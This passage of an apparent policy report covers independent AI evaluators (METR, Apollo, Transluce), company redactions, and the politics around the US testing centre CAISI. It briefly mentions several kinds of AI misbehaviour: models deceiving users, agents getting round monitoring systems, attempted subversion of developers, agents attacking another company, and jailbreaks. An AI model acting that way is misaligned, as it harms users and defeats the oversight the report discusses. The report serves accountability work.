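The method has had successes. Kahneman had found that people's day-to-day happiness stopped rising above a certain income, while Matthew Killingsworth found that it kept rising. In 2023 they reanalysed the data together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as facilitator. They concluded that happiness keeps rising with income for most people and levels off only among the unhappiest fifth.

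More often, the two sides finish almost as far apart as they started. In 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute, which Bak-Coleman counts among the groups that effective altruists have funded, published the results of an eight-week adversarial collaboration on AI risk between 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics. At the end, the typical worried participant still put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the typical sceptic put it at 0.12%. But the two groups did agree on some evidence worth looking for. For example, a finding by METR or a similar group that AI had developed certain dangerous abilities would narrow the gap a little.

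That may be enough for an evaluator, which needs both sides to accept a measurement but not to agree on what to do about it. The bigger difficulties are practical. The method is slow, and a company may want to release its model in two weeks. It also needs willing opponents whose own side still trusts them. A conservative who works with METR for years may lose standing with other conservatives, as Republican politicians can when they defend an election result.

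### Does a politically uniform staff bias the results?

*Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, by Borjas and Breznau, provides unusually direct evidence that researchers' politics can affect their results. It analyses an experiment in which 71 research teams stated their views on immigration, then used the same data to test whether immigration reduces public support for welfare programmes. Teams that favoured immigration tended to find a more positive effect on support than teams that opposed it, largely because they set up their analyses differently. An AI evaluator makes similar choices when it decides what counts as failure.

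Other evidence is more reassuring. Psychologists are mostly liberal, but when Reinero and colleagues (2020) looked at 194 psychology findings that other researchers had tried to reproduce, they found no clear difference in how often liberal-slanted and conservative-slanted findings held up. They did not test whether psychologists neglect questions that conservatives would have asked.

How much staff politics can bias a result probably depends on the test. Politics has little room to affect a judgement about whether an agent deleted a file, but much more when staff must decide whether a chatbot's answer about abortion is fair, or whether refusing to write a joke about a politician counts as a failure. For tests of dangerous behaviour, shared beliefs about AI may matter more than party. METR openly starts from the view that humanity could lose control of AI systems, which affects what it chooses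 to look for even if it grades every transcript correctly.

An evaluator could measure some of this bias itself. It could give the same 500 transcripts and rubric to two qualified teams, one drawn from the AI safety community and one from its critics, without naming the company. If the first team counted 60 cases of cheating and the second counted 58, critics would have little reason to complain about the grading. If the second counted only 25, the evaluator could publish the transcripts the teams disagreed on. To find out whether the choice of test was also biased, it would have to let each team write its own test.

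## What should an AI evaluator publish, and who may cut it?

If the transcripts that an evaluator's graders disagreed about came from an unreleased model, the company that built it could probably have them removed from the published report under the agreements that evaluators signed in 2026. Companies also decide how much evaluators see and whether to invite them back, so a report can leave out a good deal even before anyone edits it.

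### From Anthropic's records to METR's report

The best-documented case so far is METR's attempt to measure how much faster Anthropic was improving its models. That attempt concerned capabilities, but a report on deception would go through much the same steps.

In a report published in August 2026, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research by a factor of less than two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes what METR found in the private version of the report. Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR suggested that it would have been more informative to describe the speed-up as about two.

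Between August 12 and October 29, Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training metrics and interviews with researchers. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, though METR got more than it had expected. METR did not ask to run the unreleased models itself, so it drew much of its evidence from the company's own records.

METR reported on November 5 that most of its team thought Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Before publication, Anthropic had used its right to remove non-public information. METR told readers that the cuts covered most of the evidence it had found most informative, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Some cuts were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to keep private.

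Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said that the missing details had commercial value and might help rivals speed up their research. This is a fair argument, particularly to anyone who worries that AI research is moving too fast. But the redactions left readers who trust neither METR nor Anthropic with a number they couldn't test.

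Companies can also soften a report without removing anything from it. In METR's pilot assessment of four companies in early 2026, any participant could withdraw silently until it had approved the use of its private information. All four stayed, but readers can't tell whether a fifth withdrew. METR also admitted that its need for good working relationships had affected smaller decisions. It was slow to object to redactions, tried not to invite comparisons between companies, and left out some unflattering claims that it considered hard to defend and not very relevant.

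Still, METR has criticised Anthropic and kept its access. In May, METR (2026) wrote that one of Anthropic's risk reports did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on weak evidence from a staff survey. Three months later, Anthropic opened its records for the November assessment. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), released alongside that assessment, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in question was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. An evaluator afraid of losing access might have withheld that finding, though outsiders still don't know what METR chose to leave out.

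### What the agreements allow

One evaluator can work with the same company on very different terms. In September METR summarised its tests of the model Claude Mythos 5.1 for Anthropic's system card, and disclosed that Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR signed off on it (METR, 2026). A month later Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reported that the company can't veto what they publish. EconoTimes (2026), in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, reported that Anthropic can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings. Anthropic said that some information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, such as details of its computing power and training.

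These redactions should be narrow. But in the November assessment, Anthropic had the right to cut any non-public information, and it used that right extensively. METR had started the work two months before Anthropic announced the new arrangement, so the assessment may be a poor guide to how Anthropic will behave under it.

OpenAI's agreements followed in November. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* details its terms, and Mowshowitz quotes Apollo's. The table compares these terms with Anthropic's arrangement and the conditions in the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter.

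| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI | The Forum's minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Limited to agreed areas, for six people over four months | A handful of models and selected records, for six weeks | The same as senior staff who do comparable risk assessments |
| Control of the report | METR, with no company veto | Apollo publishes its own conclusions | Transluce has editorial control | The evaluator has full editorial control |
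| What the company can cut | Narrow redactions | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property, other non-public information and all results on internal-only models | Only what protects intellectual property, customers, privacy, security or public safety |

Under its own agreement with OpenAI, METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run and will set its own priorities within the agreed access. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts. Goodfire plans to publish some of its findings too.

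The ban on publishing results from internal-only models could hide the most important findings. Suppose Transluce found that a released OpenAI model deceived users in 2% of runs and an internal one did so in 12%. Its public report would contain only the 2% figure. The full report would go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which voters and legislators cannot question. Transluce can at least tell the public which access requests OpenAI refused and whether the restrictions affected its conclusions.

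Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitoring system had been off for a week, and the logs Apollo could see didn't show it, OpenAI could keep this out of the report by declining to confirm it. Apollo could then say that OpenAI had declined and explain how this limited its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain such limits as essential to the deal.

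Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before they discuss anything of substance. That requirement would deter most people with something embarrassing to report. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

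Mowshowitz noted that OpenAI had presented the programme as fulfilling the White House accord without mentioning Altman's stronger pledge. He thought this looked like a retreat, but he was glad that OpenAI had done this much without being forced to. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questioned whether Anthropic's approach would create meaningful oversight. The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) fits the November assessment, in which METR saw a great deal but could show readers little of it.

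### Delays and redactions

OpenAI can also ask evaluators to wait before they publish. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's principles for assessors include time to fix a problem before publication. Waiting makes sense if the report would otherwise show criminals how to get past a safeguard, but much less sense if the finding is that a model flatters its users. A long delay could also hold back any finding until after a release or a vote in Congress.

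Security researchers who find a flaw in a company's software often give the company a fixed period, commonly 90 days, before they publish. An AI evaluator could do the same, and include the date the company first received each finding. The Forum's letter also asks for a time limit on redaction. But almost anything about an unreleased model could count as intellectual property, so the letter's list of permitted reasons for redaction still leaves much open to dispute.

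Someone who has seen the original needs to judge whether each cut was justified. METR (2026) did this when it reviewed Anthropic's report on whether the model Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage. It read the unredacted version and assessed the scope of the redactions and Anthropic's reasons for them. After METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, Sato, a METR employee, listed what METR had redacted, including some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and said that none of it had affected the conclusions.

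That only reassures people who trust METR. Technical observers nominated by each party could better reassure the rest by reading the cut passages and reporting only whether their removal changed the conclusion.

### What a critic would need to check a result

In the coding agent example, a critic would learn most from the transcripts and the grading rules together. The critic could then recount the runs under the narrower definition of cheating, which lowers the rate from 12% to 4%, without access to the model. The critic could also see from the text of the task that every honest solution fails, which a sceptic might reasonably call a trap. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, told reporters that repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes. Repeating a test is useful, but results vary from run to run, so recounting the original transcripts settles more arguments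 about grading.

Registering a plan in advance helps readers detect selective reporting, a less visible problem. Suppose an evaluator runs 20 independent tests on a well-behaved model, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If the evaluator reports only the test that raised an alarm, readers will think it has found a real problem. If it published a list of all 20 tests beforehand, readers can ask about the other 19.

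Apollo's proposal to test developers' stated safety claims has a similar advantage, because the company has to commit itself first. At OpenAI, Apollo will examine four claims:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
- Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitoring would detect the reasoning behind it.

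One clear case of attempted subversion inside OpenAI would refute the claim about internal use, whatever anyone thinks of Apollo's politics. UK AISI, the British government's institute, also counts verifying companies' claims among the main benefits of outside evaluation. But developers can choose claims they are sure of, or word them too vaguely to refute. A claim about subversion also doesn't address the concerns of people who worry more about harm to teenagers or censorship. An evaluator would need to add questions that the company didn't choose.

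Evaluators should also publish their disagreements. METR's team disclosed that it wasn't unanimous about Anthropic's speed-up. It could go further and publish each person's estimate and reasons, so that critics could see how much the conclusion depended on a few people. A permanent error log would show over several years whether an evaluator's mistakes tended to hurt one company or one party. Certified fact-checkers already have to publish their corrections.

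### What openness costs

Publishing everything would ruin some tests. Developers train models on text from the internet, so the next model may pass a published task because its training data included the answer. An evaluator could release half its tasks after each round and write new ones. For the tasks it kept secret, it could publish a cryptographic hash, a short code that is computed from the text and changes if anyone alters a word. When it released those tasks, critics could recompute the hash to confirm that they were the originals.

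Transcripts can be dangerous too, because a record of how an agent got round a monitoring system can show others how to do it. Apollo Research shares sensitive information with as few people as practical. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, and only the researchers directly involved know the details of an unreleased model, which is given a code name for discussion. These precautions help prevent leaks, but they leave fewer colleagues who can catch a mistake. The Congressional Budget Office faces a milder version of this problem with models that contain private tax records.

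Selective quotation is harder to prevent. A set of 500 transcripts will probably include one that makes the model look monstrous and another that makes the evaluator look foolish, and partisans will find both. The evaluator can at least choose its own examples at random and print the overall rate of the behaviour beside each one.

### Does admitting uncertainty increase trust?

Experiments on other subjects suggest that stating uncertainty clearly does little harm to trust. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. People who saw a numerical range trusted the number and its source almost as much as those who saw a single figure. Vague verbal warnings that the number was uncertain reduced trust slightly more. So an evaluator would do better to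 write "12%, probably between 9% and 15%" than "12%, though this is uncertain".

That range covers only random variation across the 500 runs, not the choice of definition, which could move the result to 4%. METR had the same difficulty at Anthropic. Its main analysis found that scores on a benchmark index had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8. But other assumptions about how hard the tasks were gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

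Admitting uncertainty that nobody can quantify may be less welcome. Howe and colleagues (2019), in *Acknowledging uncertainty impacts public acceptance of climate scientists' predictions*, showed a national sample of Americans forecasts of rising sea levels. Including the best and worst cases increased trust in the scientists, but the gain disappeared when the message added that unpredictable storm surges made the full effects impossible to quantify. An honest AI evaluator would often have to make a similar admission, and should do so even if it loses the added trust.

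There is less evidence on whether openness works for both parties. Petersen and colleagues (2021) tested messages about Covid vaccines on more than 13,000 Americans and Danes. Openly describing a vaccine's drawbacks made people less willing to take it but increased their trust in health authorities. In two British experiments, Kerr and colleagues (2022) compared persuasive messages about vaccines and nuclear power with balanced ones that disclosed risks and uncertainties. People who started out neutral or negative consistently found the balanced messages more trustworthy.

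If the same is true of AI, openness would help most with whichever party distrusts the evaluator at the time, which would narrow the partisan trust gap. But the messages studied were short and about familiar subjects. People committed to one side may read a long AI report looking for bias, as the Stanford students seem to have done when they watched the news from Beirut. Kerr and colleagues also found that the persuasive message about nuclear power won more support for it, although readers trusted that message less. An evaluator that wants a particular law therefore has some reason to leave out its doubts.

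### Measurements or recommendations

In its pilot report, METR measured risk and also recommended that the whole industry adopt regular outside assessments of how developers use AI internally. According to NPR, the November assessment led other people to make recommendations, including new rules against using AI to build more powerful AI without human involvement.

Recommending a policy doesn't always damage an expert's credibility. In an experiment by Kotcher and colleagues (2017), Americans each read one of six statements by an invented climate scientist, ranging from plain information to support for a specific policy. His credibility suffered only when he called for more nuclear power plants, not when he called for limits on power plants' carbon emissions. Which policy an expert recommends therefore seems to matter more than whether they recommend one.

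Taking a side in an election is riskier. Zhang (2023), in *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, told some participants that the journal *Nature* had endorsed Joe Biden in 2020. Trump supporters who learned this trusted *Nature* much less and requested fewer of its articles on vaccines. Biden supporters hardly changed their opinion, so the endorsement mostly widened the gap in trust between the two groups. AI regulation is now somewhere between these cases, but a recommendation that sounds technical today could become part of one party's platform within a year.

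An evaluator that wants both parties to use its findings should probably follow the budget office's example and not recommend laws. It can still do more than report a percentage, which few legislators would know how to interpret. It can say whether a result crosses a threshold that someone else set beforehand, as METR did with Anthropic's early warning threshold. If Congress asks what to do, the evaluator can set out several options with the arguments for and against each.

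The exception is immediate danger. If embedded evaluators found agents attacking another company, as OpenAI's agents did in July, they should urge the company to shut the agents down at once, and go to its board and the government if it refused. Their agreement with the company must explicitly allow this, because a redaction process that takes weeks would be too slow.

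## Can a government AI evaluator stay independent of the party in power?

An evaluator that takes an urgent finding to the government relies on officials to act the same way whichever company the finding embarrasses. Governments can also do the testing themselves. A public testing centre doesn't need fees from AI companies or money from donors, and it can work with classified information, but its staff answer to politicians. CAISI, the US Commerce Department's centre, has operated under two presidents and had three names since 2023. Much of what outsiders know about its treatment in 2026 comes from anonymous officials.

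### Three names in three years

The Commerce Department set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 at President Biden's direction, and in 2024 the institute signed voluntary testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Because Congress never wrote the institute's duties into law, Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, could remake it without a vote. In June 2025 he renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, quotes Lutnick's complaint that people had long used national security as a cover for "censorship and regulations".

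The centre's work changed less than its language did. Two unnamed sources told Transformer that it was still testing advanced models as it had under Biden (*Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, July 2026). In May it had added agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect Lutnick's directives and Trump's AI action plan, according to Axios (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). The Commerce Department then deleted the part of its website describing the new agreements, without explanation.

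In April 2026 the department picked Collin Burns, a researcher who had just left Anthropic, to run CAISI, but he was out after four days. A Commerce official told Mitchell that the department had chosen someone else while Burns was still being hired. Transformer reported that the White House had stepped in, partly out of hostility to Anthropic, and Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* attributed the removal to his ties to the company. Neither article names a source for the motive. The motive is plausible because Anthropic had refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models and the defence secretary had declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain.

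There were reasonable objections to Burns. He would have supervised tests of models that his recent colleagues had built, and recusing himself from matters involving Anthropic would have kept him out of much of the job. But the administration published no rule about former employees, so outsiders couldn't tell whether it was avoiding a conflict of interest or retaliating. Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term.

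CAISI's public reports stopped in June. On June 2 Trump signed an executive order that told the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA to design classified tests of models' hacking abilities. A week later the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while they put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the article, which linked the pause to fears that new models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Some officials apparently thought the order gave a new group the work CAISI was already doing.

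The pause in CAISI's publishing is better documented than the reasons for it. The demand for openness did not come only from Trump's opponents. Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to two White House officials on June 30 asking them to let CAISI publish as much as possible. *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026) reproduces the letter in full. Budd argued that published evaluations help American researchers, and he praised CAISI's work on security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

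Fall resigned in July after about three months. CyberScoop had no further details about the circumstances. The director of NIST, CAISI's parent agency, took over as acting head (Mitchell, 2026, *Head of Federal AI Safety Org Resigns*). By mid-October the centre had its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Trump had meanwhile announced a Super Intelligence Force under four officials, which has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*).

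Two reports then suggested that the White House was taking direct control of CAISI. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a story from The Information, a technology news site, about a plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. An unnamed Commerce official said that Lutnick had invited both men six months earlier to help manage CAISI.

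The second report came from the Associated Press on November 8 and appears in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). Two former officials, also anonymous, said CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The two reports support each other, although they describe somewhat different arrangements and may share sources. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre, which still had no permanent head.

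### The case for being close to the president

The White House official who spoke to The Information blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department and said CAISI's leaders needed to be closer to the people making AI decisions. The administration's spokeswoman, Liz Huston, had earlier told the Wall Street Journal that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda. ABC News also reports an argument that being closer to Trump could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money.

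There is a serious argument for direct presidential control. CAISI's annual allocation is $10 million, and Transformer observed that nobody in the government or at the AI companies has a legal duty to listen to it. A small office that few people consult might do more good with direct access to the president. Direct control also makes it clear whom to blame. If a president's staff bury a warning and a disaster follows, voters can punish the president, but they can't vote out an independent expert.

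An evaluator's closeness to the White House can weaken trust in its findings. A finding that embarrassed the president or a friendly company would persuade sceptical Democrats more than any other, for the same reason that surprising endorsements persuade readers. It is also the finding the White House would most want to suppress. There is no public evidence that anyone has altered a CAISI result. But an evaluator run from the White House would probably be trusted much as the national vote count is, with each party's confidence rising when its own candidate wins. It would need to rebuild its reputation with half the country after every change of president.

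### When the same department can restrict a model

On June 11, 2026, Amazon chief executive Andy Jassy called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent with concerns that users could trick Anthropic's two most powerful models, Mythos and Fable, into ignoring their safeguards. The next night the Commerce Department imposed export controls so strict that Anthropic took both models offline. The department lifted the controls about two weeks later.

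Lutnick signed the letter imposing the controls. CAISI, which also answers to him, held technical meetings on the dispute, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center*. Transformer reported that CAISI seemed to have tested the model days before it went offline, and that its evaluations had little influence on what happened. The contest was mostly among people with access to the president, including Bessent and the White House chief of staff. Anthropic said that CAISI's researchers had tested its safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Because CAISI's reports were suspended, the company's statement was the only evidence the public had of that finding.

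The administration had security reasons for acting. In Axios' *They screwed us*, officials said that Anthropic had known a jailbreak was possible and released the model anyway, and that it had earlier given a foreign organisation with ties to the Chinese Communist Party access to Mythos. Anthropic answered that the government had explicitly approved Fable's release, and a source close to the company said it had withdrawn the foreign organisation's access without being threatened. But the officials, nearly all unnamed, also disliked Anthropic's tone and its choice of a cybersecurity expert whom the administration saw as a "radical Democrat". One source thought the solution might simply be a better attitude.

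A Democrat who read those remarks could reasonably suspect that the department was punishing a political enemy. Republicans would have suspected the same if Biden's Commerce Department had forced Elon Musk's xAI to withdraw a model after complaints about Musk's attitude. In either case, a later CAISI report criticising the company's safeguards would look like an attempt to justify a decision already made. Companies may also hesitate to hand over models if the results could help their regulator shut them down.

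An agency that both tests and regulates can still be trusted. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crash-tests cars, publishes the data and sets the safety standards. Carmakers know the test beforehand, and anyone can compare their scores. CAISI's role in June had neither feature, since there was no public threshold for when the government would restrict a model and the results stayed private.

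In the 1970s Congress took the National Transportation Safety Board out of the Transportation Department so that crash investigators could criticise the department's decisions. The board recommends changes but can't order them. A similarly independent CAISI could have announced in June that Anthropic's safeguards were strong, or that Jassy was right to worry, and the public could have compared its view with Lutnick's. The administration could still have restricted the models, but it would have had to explain any disagreement with the testers.

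### How the British institute survived an election

Britain's AI Security Institute began in the same month as CAISI, under Rishi Sunak's Conservative government. Labour kept the institute after winning power in July 2024. In February 2025 ministers changed "Safety" in its name to "Security" and said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech, so it also changed its remit to suit a new government. But it continued testing models, and its budget is far larger than CAISI's.

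Estimates of the funding gap between CAISI and its British counterpart depend on what counts as CAISI's money. ABC News compares CAISI's $10 million allocation with a British budget about eight times as large. Transformer also counts half of a two-year, $10 million federal loan, which brings CAISI's total to $15 million, and puts the British budget at almost six times that. The British institute also has more than three times the staff. In the documents they published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable, OpenAI and Anthropic credit the British institute with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none.

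It probably helped the British institute that British governments replace ministers but keep nearly all their officials, that both main parties wanted the institute, and that neither was feuding with one of the companies it tests. Legal protection doesn't explain the difference, because the institute started as part of a government ministry, without its own Act of Parliament, and has no power to regulate. Nor does distance from politicians, since its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's adviser on AI.

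Britain's experience suggests that an adviser's closeness to the head of government is less damaging when the testers' findings keep reaching the public. But one change of government is weak evidence, and a hostile minister could presumably reduce the institute's role as easily as Lutnick changed CAISI's. Where the parties don't already agree that the work should continue, an evaluator needs more legal protection.

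### What a founding law and a fixed term can do

A founding statute would make it harder for a secretary to rename CAISI, narrow its job or move it with a memo. It wouldn't guarantee funding. Congress stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment even though a statute had created it. A statute also wouldn't stop a president from firing CAISI's head after an unwelcome result.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics, which produces America's monthly jobs figures, was established by law and has more than a century of experience. In January 2024, the Senate confirmed Erika McEntarfer, Biden's choice for commissioner, by 86 votes to 8. On August 1, 2025, the bureau reported that employers had added only 73,000 jobs in July, and cut its estimates for May and June by a combined 258,000. Trump dismissed McEntarfer within hours, claiming without evidence that she had rigged the numbers. The law allowed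 this because a commissioner serves four years "unless sooner removed". William Beach, whom Trump had appointed commissioner in his first term, called the dismissal groundless.

The bureau's figures did not become more favorable to the president. Its next report showed only 22,000 new jobs and revised June's small gain to a loss. Career staff compile the numbers using published methods, and the bureau announces its release dates long in advance, so people would notice a missing report. These practices seem to have protected the data better than the fixed term protected the commissioner.

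Trump had told his supporters that the bad figures were fake, and the dismissal gave his opponents a new reason to doubt any good ones. An AI evaluator could lose both parties' trust in the same way, even if nobody altered its results. CAISI would be more exposed than the bureau because it is much smaller and has no schedule of reports that people expect to see.

### What the Supreme Court left of job protection

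For 90 years Congress protected the heads of some agencies by letting presidents remove them only for causes such as neglect of duty. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) ended most of that protection on June 29. Trump had fired Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, the two Democrats on the Federal Trade Commission, because their service didn't fit his priorities. The Court held, six to three, that the Constitution allowed the firings. The commission writes binding rules, punishes companies that break them and files lawsuits. The majority considered all of these executive power and said the president must be able to remove anyone who uses it.

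On the same day, the Court let Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, stay in her job while she fights her dismissal. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) describes that ruling as narrow. The ruling is little help to CAISI. The Court has singled out the Federal Reserve because it resembles the central banks of the early republic, and AI testing has no such history.

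The Slaughter decision leaves more room for a body that only tests and reports. The majority recognised that some offices have no executive power, and cited an earlier case that described "investigative and informative" work as helping Congress make laws. An evaluator that examined models with the companies' permission and published its findings might count as such an office. If Congress also let it demand access, issue licences or block releases, the evaluator would be acting against private parties, which is how the majority described executive power. So Congress may be able to give an AI evaluator these powers or protection from the president, but probably not both.

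According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the Supreme Court didn't settle whether Congress can still protect lower-ranking officers appointed by a department head from being fired without cause. CAISI's director might be one of these officers, but it would be rash to build an institution that depends on winning that case.

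### Seats for both parties

A governing board with members from both parties could choose CAISI's director and approve its tests. Reserving seats for the minority wouldn't be enough, since the Federal Trade Commission had such seats and Trump fired the members who held them. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a minimum number of members to be present, or more than a bare majority of votes. On a five-member board with three members from the president's party, a four-vote rule would require at least one vote from the other side to pass anything. A president who fired both minority members could then no longer use the board, but the rule wouldn't protect against a president who wanted the board to do nothing.

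The Federal Election Commission shows that rules against one-party control can leave an agency unable to act. After Watergate, Congress gave neither party a majority on the commission, so that neither could use campaign finance law against the other. Four of its six members must agree before it can act. In December 2020, its lawyers recommended pursuing a complaint about the $130,000 that Trump's lawyer had paid the actress Stormy Daniels before the 2016 election. When the commission voted in 2021, it split 2–2, with the other two members not taking part, and closed the case. It also lacked enough members to act for most of 2020, a presidential election year, and again from the spring of 2025.

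Preventing partisan prosecutions makes some of this paralysis unavoidable, and many people would accept it. Deadlock would be much worse in an evaluator, because it would keep the public from learning how a model behaves. The solution is to publish CAISI's reports automatically unless four of six board members vote to withhold them, so that a 3–3 split leads to publication. The board would still have to agree on which tests to run, preferably a year at a time and before anyone knew which company would do badly on them.

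### Working for Congress instead

Congress could avoid the president's removal power by putting the evaluator under its own control, like the Congressional Budget Office. The Slaughter majority said that Congress may create independent agencies to help it with its own work. The evaluator couldn't enforce anything, because the Court ruled in 1986 that Congress can't give executive functions to an official it can remove. That limit is tolerable for a body whose product is information.

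A congressional office would have a harder time getting access. AI companies give CAISI access partly because it belongs to the executive branch, which buys their products and can restrict their exports. The NSA also controls much of the intelligence needed to judge whether a model could help an attacker, and a president could slow the agency's cooperation with a congressional office. The majority in Congress could still underfund or take control of the evaluator unless the law required leaders of both parties to agree on its director.

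### A duty to publish

A legal duty to publish would have ended the silence that began in June more directly than any of these safeguards. Selective silence is particularly dangerous because it can mislead people even if every report is accurate. Suppose CAISI tests ten models from companies the White House likes and ten from companies it dislikes, and finds serious problems in four from each group. If officials withhold three of the four bad reports about the favoured companies, the public will see one bad report about those companies and four about the others, whose models will look four times as dangerous. People would be even more suspicious of CAISI if it also had to police the federal rules on ideological bias in AI.

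Some findings, such as instructions for getting past a safeguard, should stay secret, at least for a while. Under the June order, the NSA director decides when to share classified test results with developers and researchers. Congress could instead require CAISI to list every evaluation it finishes, with the model, the date and the reason for withholding anything. Senior members of both parties on the relevant committees could read the full evaluations, as they already do with some intelligence. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned Congress's right to set general procedures for agencies, so a rule like this should be safer after Slaughter than a limit on firing people.

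Someone would also have to enforce it. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act for records of the government's voluntary testing framework, and in September the two sides reached an agreement. The administration has since declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. There would be less to dispute if the statute set a fixed deadline and let members of Congress or the tested company sue if CAISI missed it.

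### What the bills would change

The AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House Science Committee took up in late June, is the more modest of two proposals that Transformer describes. It would write CAISI's existence and present work into law, raise its funding to $20 million and order a study of whether to move it out of NIST. Some lawmakers have discussed moving it to the Energy, State or Defense departments, since the Commerce Department's job of promoting business can conflict with safety. Moving it might reduce that conflict, but the president would still choose the secretary in charge.

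The draft Great American AI Act goes much further. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released it on June 4. It would authorise $100 million for CAISI, move it out of NIST and have it license private "independent verification organizations". Large developers would need a licensed organisation to examine their models for catastrophic risks, though they wouldn't have to follow its recommendations. Many Democrats objected to how far the draft would override state AI laws, and by July it had little chance of passing in this Congress.

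Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* compares the draft with proposals that Anthropic and OpenAI made at about the same time. Fathom has promoted private verification for two years, so it isn't neutral, but it is open about where the plans differ.

| Proposal | Who would examine the models | What CAISI would decide | What could follow a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft Great American AI Act | Private organisations that CAISI licenses | How safe models must be | The US or a participating state's attorney general could go to court |
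| Anthropic's framework | Qualified evaluators, with licensing and pooled funding | How safe models must be | The government could block or deter a release |
| OpenAI's blueprint | An auditor that the developer hires | How to carry out the audit | The government could advise the developer |

The draft would require the verifier to report imminent threats to the US attorney general, whom the president appoints, and to the attorney general of every state that had joined the scheme. This is the draft's most useful feature for trust between the parties, because if both Republican and Democratic states took part, no White House could easily suppress a warning. State attorneys general are politicians too, and some would probably go after companies their voters dislike, but they would need to convince a judge before stopping a release.

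Licensing is the weak point, because an administration could use it to shut out evaluators it disliked, as it could with a clearinghouse. Deciding which private firms may do this work is also almost certainly an executive power under Slaughter, so the draft would give CAISI much more influence while making it harder to protect from the president. Published licensing criteria and a right of appeal to a court would help under any administration.

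Both proposals lapse in January unless Congress passes them first, and Democrats will control the next Congress. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the Slaughter majority, expects presidents to veto laws that reduce their power over agencies, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. Safeguards that begin in January 2029 might be more likely to become law, because they wouldn't reduce Trump's own power and neither party could be sure whose president they would restrain.

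## Can the political slant of an AI model be measured in a way both parties accept?

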